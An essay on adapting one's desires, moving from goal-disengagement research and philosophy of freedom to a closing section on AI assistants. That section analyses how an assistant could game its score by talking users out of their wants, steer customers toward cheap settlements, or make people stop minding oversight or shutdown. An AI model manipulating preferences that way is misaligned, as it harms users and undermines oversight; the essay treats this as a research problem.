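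The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues divide the process into two steps. A person first disengages, so she no longer pursues the goal or feels attached to it. She then re-engages by finding another route to the same larger aim, settling for a smaller version of it, or taking up a different aim. The worker could apply to be shift lead at the warehouse across the road, ask to train new starters, or join a choir.

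The largest review of this research, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell and colleagues, 2025), covers 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. The table gives its average correlations.

| | Letting go of goals | Taking up new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Distress overall | −0.12 | −0.21 |
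| Depression | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Anxiety | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Stress | −0.25 | −0.32 |

People who let go of goals more readily had somewhat less distress but no more wellbeing (the association, −0.03, was too small to tell apart from zero). People who took up new goals had less distress and more wellbeing, including a stronger sense of purpose. Riddell and colleagues call letting go a "pressure release valve". It may end the pain of repeated failure, but it gives a person nothing to enjoy or get better at. This is roughly the difference between a hedonist's objection to an unmet desire, which is that it hurts, and an objective-list theorist's objection to an evening with nothing worthwhile in it.

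All these links are modest. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for less than 7 per cent of the differences in wellbeing between people. Most of the studies also measured people only once. The usual questionnaire covers how people tend to react when they have to give up a goal, so it measures something close to temperament. Cheerful people may find new goals more easily, and more optimistic people did tend to do so. In the third or so of studies that followed people over time or ran experiments, letting go was still linked to less distress (−0.12) and finding new goals to more wellbeing (0.29). Riddell and colleagues nevertheless rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, because results varied widely and journals may have favoured positive ones. Most participants also came from Western countries.

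Wrosch's theory predicts that people feel worse if they give up a goal in their minds but keep pursuing it, or if they stop pursuing it but stay attached to it. The first case is awkward for the Stoics because it sounds like a Stoic who asks for a raise without needing to get it. She could reply that she has replaced the goal of getting the raise with the goal of asking well, and so has re-engaged with a new goal. If so, the research supports her, provided that she really does care about asking well and isn't only consoling herself.

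Other people can influence when someone gives up a goal. In three of the results that Riddell and colleagues pooled, people who had received negative feedback about whether a goal suited them were more likely to drop it, with a correlation of 0.45. Three results are too few to rely on, but they fit the worry about advisers who misreport the odds. Research has not yet established when a person ought to give up a goal. Riddell told Curtin University that the next step is to find out when people should keep going or change course, "without giving up too early".

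### Courses in mindfulness and Stoicism

Trials of mindfulness courses can test cause and effect because researchers assign people to a course at random. In 2021 Julieta Galante and colleagues reviewed 136 such trials with adults who were not patients. On average, people who took a course ended up less anxious, depressed and distressed than people who got nothing. The courses were not clearly better than other programmes for the same problems, so some of the benefit may come from spending eight weeks in a supportive group.

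The results of the MYRIAD trial, published in 2022, were less encouraging. The trial involved 84 British schools and more than 8,000 pupils who were 11 to 13 at the start. In some schools, teachers gave mindfulness lessons, while the rest kept their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. A year later, the pupils who had learned mindfulness had no lower risk of depression and no better wellbeing than the others. Most of them had hardly practised at home, so the trial is better evidence about mindfulness lessons in schools than about regular meditation.

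Researchers have studied Stoic training much less. Participants in Stoic Week fill in questionnaires before and after, and on average report more satisfaction with their lives at the end. But they chose to take part, many drop out before the second questionnaire, and there is usually no comparison group. A few small trials have randomly assigned people to Stoic exercises, including one by Alexander MacLellan and Nazanin Derakshan (2021) with people who worry a lot.

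These studies mainly measured moods and habits of thought, such as distress, worry and rumination. They did not establish whether people wanted fewer things. A worker who feels calmer after eight weeks of meditation may crave the promotion less, or she may want it just as much but sleep better.

### Meditation before a dull task

The experiments in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (Hafenbrack and Vohs, 2018) came closer to measuring desire. In the first, 109 American adults heard a recording of either a 15-minute breathing meditation or the same speaker telling them to think about whatever came to mind. They were then told they were about to do a set of difficult word puzzles. Those who had meditated were less motivated to do the puzzles and willing to spend less time on them.

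The result held up when the researchers changed the details. In France, 148 adults with jobs were less motivated to edit a student's cover letters after meditating, even when the instructions described the task as enjoyable. Another 90 Americans were less motivated to retype a software company's privacy policy, although the best typists could win ten dollars. In one experiment, the questions included how much people *wanted* to do the task. Across six experiments with 745 people, meditation lowered motivation by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.)

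But the meditators did the work just as well. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, including some that Hafenbrack and Vohs had never published, meditators performed 0.07 standard deviations better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that two effects cancelled out. Meditators thought less about the future and felt less energetic, which lowered their motivation, but they also put their worries aside, which helped them concentrate. An experiment in which people thought of uses for a brick gave some support to the idea that putting worries aside helped.

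These results would puzzle an employer who hoped that meditation would make people work harder. But in INSEAD Knowledge's *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Motivation*, an article about the research, a meditation instructor at a large American company says chief executives like mindfulness because it makes employees responsible for reducing their own stress. The meditators solved as many puzzles and typed as many words as everyone else, so the article goes too far when it adds that mindfulness seems to discourage people from working hard.

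Later studies suggest that the effect is limited. In a randomised trial, Oberleiter, Wainig and Tran (2022) found that a brief mindfulness exercise had no overall effect on motivation that comes from outside pressure. Aidan Smyth and Marina Milyavskaya tested a ten-minute session. According to Carleton University's *Mindfully Motivated*, it may have sustained or increased people's motivation towards their own goals, but not towards a laboratory task. If both this and the original finding are right, a worker who meditates in her break might care less about the afternoon's parcels and just as much about becoming shift lead, which is the opposite of what a stingy employer would want. But ten minutes of breathing is very different from years of Buddhist training, and none of these experiments shows what that training would do.

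### Calmer voters

Brett Ford, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2018) more directly tested the suspicion that contentment makes people easier to govern. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, they studied 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton and were upset that Donald Trump had won. They examined reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently so that it is less upsetting. Epictetus recommended something very similar.

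Across six studies, voters who reappraised more took, or planned to take, less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. The average link was −0.21 on a scale much like a correlation. The link was weakest, and could have been due to chance, in the one test in which researchers followed up two months later to ask 145 people what they had actually done.

People who calm down easily might also care less about politics, so the last two studies were experiments. The researchers showed 600 voters a video about Trump's first hundred days. They asked about half of them to reappraise it, for example by telling themselves that in 20 years it would look like "a blip", and asked the rest to react naturally. Reappraisal reduced negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations, but it did not reduce how much political action people planned to take. The reappraisal group planned slightly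 more in both experiments, though the differences could be chance.

Ford and colleagues still argue that reappraisal reduces action by reducing negative emotion, since people who felt less of it planned to do less, and that something else offset this effect. Some voters may have resented being told to calm down and become more determined, but the researchers did not measure resentment. They also assigned people to reappraise, not to feel a certain amount of anger, so the link between anger and action is still only a correlation.

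They then asked more than 1,000 Americans about their daily reactions to politics. In the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, Ford says that people who cope better with political stress also seem less likely to get involved. The team then ran new experiments that assigned people different ways of handling their feelings, and reported that the results supported this trade-off between coping and involvement. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 experiments gave.

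Nieman Lab reports that people who coped by accepting their emotions, without trying to change them, had greater wellbeing and were no less politically active. This is close to the first step of the Buddhist practice of watching feelings. The finding is a correlation, so the worker can't be sure that acceptance would have the same effects for her.

### Whether people stop asking for what they are owed

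Some of the most relevant evidence comes from a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Ford and colleagues cite an experiment in which players who were asked to reappraise accepted more unfair offers. In a related experiment, the players making the offers reappraised, and they made more unfair ones because they felt less guilty. So if a worker and her manager both take calming advice, the manager may treat her less fairly and she may be more willing to accept it.

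Ford and colleagues also cite research on when reappraisal helps. Among people whose stress came from things they could control, those who were good at reappraisal had worse psychological health. This fits the research on goals, which mostly concerns goals people are struggling to reach. It also supports Bovens's view that adapting makes most sense when a person can't change her situation.

In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see their society as just, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. This belief may be comforting. In a large New Zealand survey, Danny Osborne and Chris Sibley (2013) found that among people who thought the system was fair, feeling worse off than other people was less closely linked to distress, and feeling that one's group was worse off was less closely linked to support for protest.

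Psychologists disagree about how far this goes. Jost and his colleagues had argued that disadvantaged people are sometimes the most likely to defend the system, but Mark Brandt (2013) found little support for this in surveys of about 150,000 people. The comfort also may not last. Erin Godfrey and colleagues followed disadvantaged American pupils through middle school. Those who started out believing their society was fair had higher self-esteem at first, but it then fell and their behaviour got worse. All of these studies are surveys, and people may think a system is fair because they are doing well in it.

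None of this quite shows that people give up their claims when they feel less distress. A player who accepts an unfair offer of two dollars out of ten may still think she should have had five. Protest is also only one way to press a claim. To find out whether the worker's claims had shrunk along with her wants, researchers would have to ask her, before and after the advice, what she thinks the company owes her and how much she minds not having it.

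## Changing one's own desires and having them changed by others

At researchers' request, some voters told themselves that Donald Trump's first hundred days would one day look like a blip. Epictetus's pupils practised something similar because they wanted to be free. If two people end up equally calm and wanting the same few things, does it matter that one chose to change and somebody else changed the other?

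### The inner citadel and the tyrant

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, imagines a man with a wounded leg. He can try to heal it, but if the cure is too difficult he can cut the leg off and train himself to want nothing that requires it. Berlin thinks Stoics, Buddhist sages and many kinds of ascetics chose the amputation. He also compares them to a king who can't defend his long frontiers and gives up land until he holds only an "inner citadel" that nobody else can enter. A tyrant can't coerce such a person by threatening prison or the death of people he loved, because he no longer cares about either.

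Comparing this to cutting off a wounded leg is unfair to Epictetus, who praised the parent who stays beside a sick child. A Stoic can ask for a raise while refusing to let her happiness depend on getting it. But the comparison does fit the warehouse worker if she gives up every unmet desire.

Berlin argues mainly against a definition of freedom that he finds in John Stuart Mill, on which being free means being able to do what one wishes. Suppose the worker wishes to do ten things and her manager prevents four of them. By this definition, she becomes completely free as soon as she stops wishing to do those four, even if her manager is the one who changes her wishes. Berlin imagines a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader" (a 1950s phrase for advertisers who work on unconscious wishes), who conditions people into losing their original wishes and embracing the life he has invented for them. Mill's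 definition implies that this liberates them, but Berlin thinks the result is "the very antithesis of political freedom", so the definition must be wrong.

The argument shows that a person's freedom depends on what other people leave her able to do, including things she doesn't happen to want. Theorists who try to rank people's freedom still run into the same problem. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) explains that a ranking based on people's all-things-considered preferences may count it as a gain in freedom when they adapt to having less. One proposed remedy is to count only reasonable preferences, but then somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

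Berlin's example of the amputated leg makes his case against the sages look stronger than it is. He accepts that self-denial may bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength, and denies only that it increases liberty. A man who hides from an enemy by locking himself indoors may be freer than if he had been caught, but hardly freer than if he had beaten the enemy. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, describes the people Berlin worried about as metaphorically free while literally unfree. The worker who stops wanting the promotion, though, has exactly as many options as before. She shouldn't call the change a liberation, but she may still have a good reason to make it if she wants peace of mind. Berlin warns that only death makes a person completely safe from being hurt, which is a reason to limit self-denial but not to reject it entirely.

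His argument also fails to distinguish the sage from the conditioned subject, since neither has gained any options. The difference would be obvious to the tyrant, because he can't make the sage obey him, while the people he has conditioned obey without being threatened.

### The fox who was no Buddhist

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, looked for the difference in how a person's desires change. The title comes from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who cares only about satisfying wants should see no loss if somebody keeps the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor reason to keep them from him. A manager's reasoning is circular in the same way if he refuses a worker's requests for promotion until she gives up, then passes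 her over because she has stopped asking.

Elster says that the fox in the sour grapes fable changes his preference without noticing, because a blind drive pulls his desires into line with what he can get. In character planning, by contrast, a person sees that she can't have something and deliberately works on her own wants. Elster adds that the fox tends to go too far and belittle what he can't have, while someone who plans can stop once her wants fit her options. She usually gets there by finding more to like in what she has.

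Elster opens the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 edition) with a quotation from the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarks that the fox's verdict on the grapes would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes, when he ought to have denounced the illusion of desire. A Buddhist fox could admit that the grapes were probably delicious but would give up the idea that eating them could satisfy him for good. By this standard, the Buddha's half-brother Nanda made a bad start, since he decided that the woman who had called him home looked like a burnt monkey and stopped wanting her for that reason.

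Kolm's remark suggests asking the worker what she now thinks of the job. If she says that it is a good job but she no longer needs it, she has changed her desire. If she says that only a fool would take it, she may be talking like the fox. But people can also put themselves off something without believing anything false. Bovens gives the example of a smoker who finds the shop closed and turns his attention to something he already knew, that smoking is bad for him. The worker could likewise dwell on the phone calls that shift leads get on Sundays. The calls are real, but if she never considers the pay, she will misjudge the job without believing anything false.

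Deliberate change also has limits. In his preface, Elster admits that he was once too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own characters, and he now sees hubris in the idea that one can be the master of one's soul. Some states come only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake. Bovens describes a person who tries to become self-forgetful because she finds it a beautiful way to be, and ends up thinking about herself more than ever.

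People who want to change themselves therefore often go about it indirectly. The philosopher Blaise Pascal advised anyone who could not make himself believe in God to attend Mass and act as if he did. In the 1950s, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith gave participants a boring task, then asked them to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those paid only a little to say so were more likely to believe it afterwards than those paid more, apparently because they needed some other explanation for having said it. Bovens points out that Pascal's reader decides to pretend, whereas the experimenters manipulated people into it, but that the mechanism is the same from then on. So even if we had a complete description of what went on in the worker's mind, we might still need to know how the process started to tell whether she changed herself or somebody else changed her.

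### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks Elster was right to separate sour grapes from character planning, but finds three different dividing lines in his book and rejects them all:

- Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too.
- He calls it unconscious, but people also become hungry or sleepy without consciously deciding to, and nobody thinks that this threatens their autonomy.
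- He says that in character planning a person's wishes about her own wishes do the shaping. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who has learned to want only obedient desires, and who unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Here the higher wish looks like the one to worry about.

Colburn starts instead from autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and nothing may distort that reflection. Covert influence distorts it. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as she doesn't know that it does.

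He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If the manager tells them about the adverts, some may lose the desire and others may find reasons of their own to keep it, but either way the adverts alone no longer explain what they sincerely want. Similarly, once the fox sees that he calls the grapes sour only because they are out of reach, he can't go on believing it for that reason.

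A worker who plans her own character can know the full explanation for her change in desires and still keep the change. She might say that she stopped wanting a promotion because she was unlikely to get it and wanting it kept her awake. Colburn even allows that she could go to an expert who changes people's preferences by hidden methods, as long as she openly decides to do so.

Suppose she learns from the wellbeing app that her employer pays for its messages because contented staff ask for less. The influence was covert if her new contentment depended on not knowing this, but probably wasn't if she thinks it over and still finds the advice good. This test is useful because its result can differ between two people who received identical messages.

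But Colburn says only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything more. A government could meet this condition and still raise children to be content with their rank, by telling them exactly why it was doing so. They might even grow up to agree with it. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, offers a different test, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. A worker who scorns a promotion but would gladly take the same job at another company fails this test, but people raised by the candid government could pass it, since their preferences could be perfectly coherent.

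### When somebody has shaped the judge as well

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks that how a person acquired a preference matters less than whether she would endorse it if she examined it. Breakey summarises the test as whether she could autonomously keep the preference, and supports it with the case of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. Amy is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Anyone who stopped her playing because of how her parents had treated her would be harming her a second time.

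The endorsement has to be informed, however. Breakey quotes Epictetus on girls of fourteen who notice that men value them only for pleasure, and who begin to adorn themselves and place all their hopes in that. They have adapted to what they can see, without knowing what other lives might offer them or how soon the men will lose interest. Breakey expects that they would not endorse the preference if they knew.

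A harder problem arises when someone has also shaped the standards by which a person endorses her desires. According to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person acts freely, roughly speaking, when she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. In *Making Do*, Zimmerman (2000) favours this theory but fears that it has a repellent consequence. If freedom lies in wholeheartedly wanting the desires that move us, a person with almost no choices could become free by resigning herself to what she has. To make people free in this sense, Berlin's tyrant would only have to condition their wish to have certain wants as well as the wants themselves.

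Some philosophers have therefore added a condition about how a person acquired her desires. Zimmerman reports that Frankfurt has been reluctant to do this. Zimmerman's own proposal gives the past only a small role. It is mainly about what a manipulated person does now about the manipulation, and why she is trying to embrace her desires.

A person's endorsement of her desires can still count for something even if others have shaped her. Everyone gets standards from somewhere, usually from parents, teachers and friends, so we can't listen only to people nobody has influenced, because there are none. Berlin also warns against dismissing what people say they want, because rulers who claim to know a person's "real" self feel free to ignore her actual wishes, and even to torture her on that self's behalf.

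It seems better to treat the worker's endorsement of her changed desires as evidence, which is weaker the more her judgement depends on people who gain from her answer. Suppose she has read the app's messages every morning for a year and now says she is glad to have stopped wanting promotion. If she read nothing else, she may be partly repeating the messages. If she also talked to her union, applied elsewhere and heard from a friend who enjoys being a shift lead, her answer is much stronger evidence, even if she gives it in the same words.

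### Five ways to stop pursuing something

Breakey thinks that critics of adaptive preferences have run together several different things. He separates five, which the table applies to the promotion.

| What happens | What becomes of the desire | The worker's view |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | She keeps it but thinks it wrong to act on it | It is greedy to want to be above her workmates |
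| Resignation | She keeps it but thinks it gives nobody a reason to act | She would love the job, but nothing she does or wants makes any difference |
| Hellenistic adaptation | She loses it because it was making her unhappy | It is a good job, and she no longer wants it |
| Sour grapes | She loses it because she now thinks the thing is bad | Nobody sensible would want that job |
| Habitual disparagement | She hides it under dislike | She thinks only of the early starts, but would accept at once if her manager offered |

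Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the period when the Epicurean and Stoic schools arose. Besides making the worker happier, it can give her more control over her life, since her happiness no longer depends on her manager. It also doesn't require her to believe anything false about the job.

Breakey doesn't require a person to follow a Stoic training programme. People who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up are also shaping their desires, and he includes cases where a desire fades with little conscious thought. The person must at least be aware on some level that she is getting nowhere, be dissatisfied with this and have no reason to expect better. This resembles Elster's blind drive, but Colburn's account gives us a way to distinguish them. If the worker discovers that she drifted into not wanting the job because wanting it was making her miserable,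 she can accept that explanation and carry on, whereas the fox can't accept the explanation for his own change of desire.

Offering the worker the job would help sort out some of these cases. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, quotes a similar test from Elster. He says that if someone wants to do a thing and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped her want. A worker who turns down a real offer and stays in her post passes this test. One who has never had an offer can't pass it, though she may feel the same about her post. The test can also give the wrong answer, because a person who has spent years learning that such jobs are not for people like her might turn down a real offer too.

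### Women who did not complain

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned about people who have very little and don't complain. His main example, which Nussbaum retells, is a survey that a public health institute conducted near Calcutta a year after famine struck Bengal in 1943. The people surveyed included many widows and widowers. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did so, and none of them chose "indifferent". Widows tended to have worse food and health than other people, but a government that measured need by complaints would have sent doctors to the widowers instead.

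The survey recorded what people said, so it can't show whether the widows felt well or felt ill and thought it pointless to mention. Nussbaum's own cases are more detailed. Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln, did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them about their situation. Afterwards, they were much less content and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The share of their wants that were met must have fallen sharply, yet Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back.

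Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that putting up with it was part of a woman's lot. She didn't yet see herself as having rights that he was violating. She later left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

Nussbaum accepts some adaptation. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and thinks it was sensible to give that up. She criticises Elster as too suspicious of such changes because he looks only at how they happen. In her view, what a person gives up also matters, since people have a right to safety, enough food and equal treatment at work, but not to be an opera star. She also quotes Mill's remark that men want in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and so raise girls to think submission is their ideal.

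Critics ask whether a reformer who changes these women's wants is brainwashing them in turn. The same tests should apply to the reformer. The Andhra Pradesh programme changed what the women wanted, and they were happy with the result, but a worker might also be happy with the result of a year of contentment messages. Unlike those messages, the programme could work without anyone hiding its purpose, and it taught the women facts about food and water that they could check for themselves. They also ended up asking the government for more, and a government acting for its own convenience would not usually fund a programme with that result.

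Breakey replies that Vasanti still hated the abuse, so she had not adapted her preference at all. She was resigned to the abuse as a fact of life, and she had also learned that her own happiness didn't count. He thinks this is true of many of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples. A reformer can correct the belief that women must put up with violence without telling them that they don't know what they want. Breakey's argument is convincing about Vasanti, and Nussbaum herself says that Vasanti's adaptation was the shallowest of the three. It is less convincing about Jayamma, who didn't think the division of work at the kiln was bad, or about the village women, who had never known clean water. These women seem hardly to have had a desire to give up, whereas Hellenistic adaptation involves giving up a desire after finding it hopeless.

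A person can put up with something terrible without being irrational. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* surveyed lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, and found that people often described her attitude as rational, free and true to who she is. If she has no money and nowhere to go, staying may be the best choice open to her. That doesn't excuse her husband, or mean that she would stay if she had somewhere else to live.

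### What adapted wants can settle

Breakey concludes that Hellenistic adaptation gives a person genuine reasons to accept or refuse what others propose to do to her. If the worker no longer wants to be shift lead, her manager should not promote her for her own good. But her preference made sense in her circumstances, and someone with better chances might have no reason to share it. Breakey gives the example of a woman in an illiberal society who decides that a career is not for her. She may be right about herself, but if she concludes that a career is also wrong for her daughters, however the society changes, she is reasoning like the fox. He therefore argues that adapted wants are not good reasons for deciding what resources and opportunities other people should have.

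He adds that people can adapt sensibly only if they know roughly what to expect, and he gives this as one reason for governments to keep to settled laws. The worker gets two days' notice of her shifts, so she knows very little about what she would be adapting to.

Consent and allocation are harder to separate when many people adapt at once. Suppose all thirty of her colleagues stop minding the short notice, and each agrees to it for herself. Everyone in the warehouse has then consented to working without proper notice. On Breakey's view, the company still can't assume that the next person it hires should accept the same terms. She hasn't agreed to them yet and may have two small children.

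## How an AI could gain by lowering what people ask for

A manager who wanted thirty people to stop minding short notice would have to persuade them one at a time, and some would realize what he was doing. An AI assistant could talk to all thirty on the same evening, and it might talk them out of wanting proper notice even if nobody at the company had planned it.

### The cheaper way to a higher score

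Suppose a developer scores an assistant on the fraction of each user's wants that are met, and the warehouse worker starts with six of her ten wants met. The assistant could help her get a raise and a shorter commute by finding out what other warehouses pay, drafting her request and looking for someone who drives in from her part of town. Say this takes 8 units of computing time and raises the fraction to 8/10, or 0.8. The assistant could instead use 1 unit on a soothing conversation in which she gives up all four unmet wants, which raises the fraction to 6/6, or 1.0. Per unit of computing time, the help adds 0.025 to the score and the soothing conversation adds 0.4, sixteen times as much.

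The difference arises mostly because computing time isn't free and her manager doesn't agree to everything. Without those obstacles, the assistant could score just as well by getting her all four things.

This can happen without malice, because training by reward tries out many replies and makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. If some replies happen to leave people wanting less, those replies score higher and training produces more of them. The developer may see the average score rise and conclude that users are getting more of what they want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, and that things can go wrong even when both sides pursue apparently reasonable goals. If the worker stops asking about pay after a month, the record of her requests won't show why.

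A developer could count the wants met instead of measuring the fraction met. Help would then score 8 and the soothing conversation 6. But the assistant could raise its score by giving her new wants that are easy to satisfy, much as Parfit's imaginary drug gave its user a new craving every morning.

### Other ways the advice could pay

Developers also train assistants on users' ratings. A user rates the advice after receiving it, so she judges it by whatever wants the conversation has left her with. If the worker feels calmer, she may click the thumbs-up even though her pay hasn't changed. Ratings can miss influence altogether. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which personalised AI advice changed people's behaviour without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI, except that people whose advice referred to their own context said they felt more influenced.

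The company that runs the assistant may save money too. Suppose a customer's 80-euro kettle breaks while it is under guarantee, and the shop's assistant persuades her that a 10-euro voucher is fair and that arguing for more isn't worth her time. The shop saves 70 euros, and she may give the chat five stars even though she was entitled to the full amount. This can happen without the shop asking for it, if the shop rewards the assistant for closing cases cheaply. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve people's wishes while gradually shifting them in commercially or politically valuable directions. Most businesses would rather have customers who want more, though. A company gains from people wanting less mainly when it has to pay for what they want, as employers and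 insurers do.

A more speculative possibility is an AI that needs resources for some task of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire physical and computing resources and defend itself against interference. Such a machine would have more electricity if people wanted less of it. It would also face fewer interruptions if people stopped wanting explanations of what it was doing, or stopped minding that they couldn't switch it off. Lowering people's wants for these reasons would take long-range planning, whereas a badly chosen score is enough to produce the soothing conversation or the kettle voucher.

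### Russell's worry

Russell lists among the unsolved problems of his field how to keep AI systems from having an incentive "to change human preferences in order to make them easier to satisfy". The problem affects his own proposal, in *Human Compatible* (2019), for machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. The uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. But the machine could also achieve its objective by changing people's preferences.

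*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, reports Russell's answer that the machine should aim at people's actual preferences and not at a proxy for them. The summary's author doesn't see how this would work. Aiming at actual preferences might stop an assistant from tricking the worker into ticking "satisfied" on a form. It helps much less if she really has stopped wanting the raise, because then her actual preferences are satisfied.

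Russell believed that something similar was already happening on social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learn to make people's clicks more predictable. In support, he cites an article he co-wrote for *Wired*. Even if he is right, making people predictable is different from making them want less, because someone whose clicks are predictable may still want a lot.

### Her old wants or her new ones

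Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the worry into mathematical form, with Russell among the co-authors. The usual model of a learning machine has states of the world, actions, and a fixed rule that assigns a reward to each step. They let the person change as well. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action, and *θ* is everything that affects how the person judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, then the model gives the probability

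*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

of moving to a new state *s*′ and a new way of judging *θ*′. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which *θ* does the judging, and the designer has to choose.

In the paper's example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one +100. If the assistant's reward is always Bob's opinion at the time, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and its best plan is to convert him and keep showing him more.

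The table shows how three of the rules they compare apply to the worker. For the last rule, it assumes that without the assistant, she would have stopped minding the short notice for her shifts.

| Whose wants decide the score | Help her get two things | Talk her out of four |
|---|---|---|
| The wants she has afterwards | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| The wants she started with | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
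| The wants she would have had without the AI | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

Scoring the assistant by her original wants removes its reward for talking her out of them, but it also gives the assistant no reason to accept changes she welcomes. If she decides next year that she would rather train as a nurse, the assistant still scores well by pushing her towards the shift lead post. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking after he might have begun to question it. Similarly, the assistant would have no reason to help someone who hoped Epictetus would make her need the promotion less, unless her original wants included a wish to change. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can represent such wishes about one's own wants only indirectly.

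Updating the list from time to time may not help either. If the assistant has talked the worker out of wanting a promotion by December, her January list won't include one.

Scoring an assistant by people's original wants doesn't remove every reason to influence them either. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his own rating is −10 at every step.

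A developer might try scoring the assistant over a shorter period. Suppose that helping the worker scores 0.8 a week. Talking her out of her wants irritates her and scores 0.4 a week for five weeks, then 1.0 a week after that. Persuasion has the higher total only after week fifteen, so an assistant scored over a month would help her and one scored over a year would persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if changing someone raises the average reward enough in the long run, changing them is the best plan under a long enough scoring period. But short periods reward tricks that work at once, such as misleading headlines that win a click today and lose the reader's trust later.

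Their most cautious rule lets the AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, under every set of wants they could come to have. This is strict enough to block even ordinary help. If the assistant *could* persuade the worker that wanting a raise is greedy, the rule forbids helping her get one, because she would object to the raise once persuaded.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and conclude that each one either risks influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that the rules can fail, but not how often real assistants do. They also show that the formulas can't always be used to tell good influence from bad. If the assistant encouraged Bob to go jogging, which he hated at first and then loved, the numbers could be the same. A Stoic teacher and a stingy employer could also produce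 the same change in the worker's *θ*.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on this work. They think the most cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever their designers intend. They therefore propose that an AI aim at a person's wellbeing, within limits on how far it may change what she wants. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch. The AI would have to estimate her wellbeing from what she does and says, which its own advice may already have changed.

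### Lower salary targets for some people

Studies of bias, dependence and emotional support provide some related evidence, but none shows an AI lowering people's wants for its own benefit. Researchers could test for this directly by training two copies of an assistant, one scored on how well it meets users' original wants and the other on how well it meets their later ones, then comparing what each copy's users still want after a few months.

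Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four language models for salary advice. The imaginary user was applying for a junior or senior job in Denver, in one of five fields, and wanted to know what salary to request first. The prompts were the same except for a few words about the user, such as "I am a female" or "I am a refugee". Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B each answered every version 30 times.

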